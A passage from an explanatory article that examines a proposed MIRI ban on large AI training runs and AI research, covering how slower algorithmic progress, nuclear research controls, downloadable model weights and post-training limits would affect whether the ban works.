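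Nobody has measured how much such a ban would slow progress. It would have to slow progress sixfold, cutting the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2-fold, for the single gaming card to need 25 years instead of 4.2 to match the cluster. With a tenfold slowdown, the card would need about 42 years, and the yearly gain would be about 12%, only slightly more than the 9% yearly loss of chips.

People who want to slow AI disagree about whether algorithmic progress can be held back. One participant in an online debate was about 85% confident that stopping large industrial investment would be enough. In that participant's view, ordinary computer science could continue, but the authorities would probably visit anyone who published a way to double training efficiency. Critics replied that many useful experiments need few chips, that far more people would study AI privately than have ever tried to improve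 nuclear weapons, and that someone might discover a much more efficient method through theory alone.

Nuclear controls are a mixed precedent for a ban on AI research. Governments would quickly intervene if someone built a laser system to enrich uranium, but another participant believed that the basic laser research behind it was legal everywhere. His former doctoral supervisor had written a book chapter on the technique in the 1980s without mentioning the danger. A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce, because an AI researcher can test an idea on a gaming card, while someone with a new enrichment method still needs uranium.

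MIRI's case for the ban is strong if progress would otherwise continue at close to threefold a year. It is weaker if most progress depends on large training runs, because the limit on training would then prevent much of that progress by itself. The ban would still offer some protection against a rare breakthrough, but the authorities would find that kind of discovery the hardest to prevent.

### Models that anyone can already download

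Owners of leftover chips can start from a published model instead of training one from scratch. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on a chip with enough memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times MIRI's limit, and repeating that training on one H100 would take 400 years. But the trained model fits on one H100, because its 120 billion weights fill 60 GB at four bits per weight.

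Models that fit on a single gaming card are improving quickly. The version of GPT-4 released in March 2023 scored 21.5 on a widely used index of ten AI tests. By July 2025, a version of the South Korean model EXAONE 4.0 with only 1.2 billion weights had passed 25, according to the data in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*. This small model needs about 2.4 GB of memory at two bytes per weight, so almost any gaming card can run it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than 300 times as many weights, reached the same level just a year earlier.

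EXAONE is an extreme case, and the critic of MIRI's estimate couldn't explain its score. The index also favors recent models, because developers now train for the kinds of tasks it includes. Alibaba's models are a more typical example. At four bits per weight, Qwen2.5-72B needs 36 GB, too much for an RTX 5090. Its better successor, released seven and a half months later, needs 15 GB and fits on an RTX 4090. This evidence is from 2025, and it doesn't show that a gaming card could run the best models of the time.

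A halt would slow this improvement, since each better small model comes from a new training run. But people could still modify the models they had through further training ("post-training"), up to the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP.

Changes within that limit could make a model much more capable. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training advances have typically improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would, and that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more. If someone found another 10-fold improvement that took less than 10²³ FLOP to apply, gpt-oss-120B could become as capable as a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do 10²³ FLOP of post-training in about six months at 40% utilization. The draft's research rules also don't cover methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts.

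Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be much more intrusive. If the model's weights were already public, MIRI's exemption for small clusters would let people run it without monitoring.
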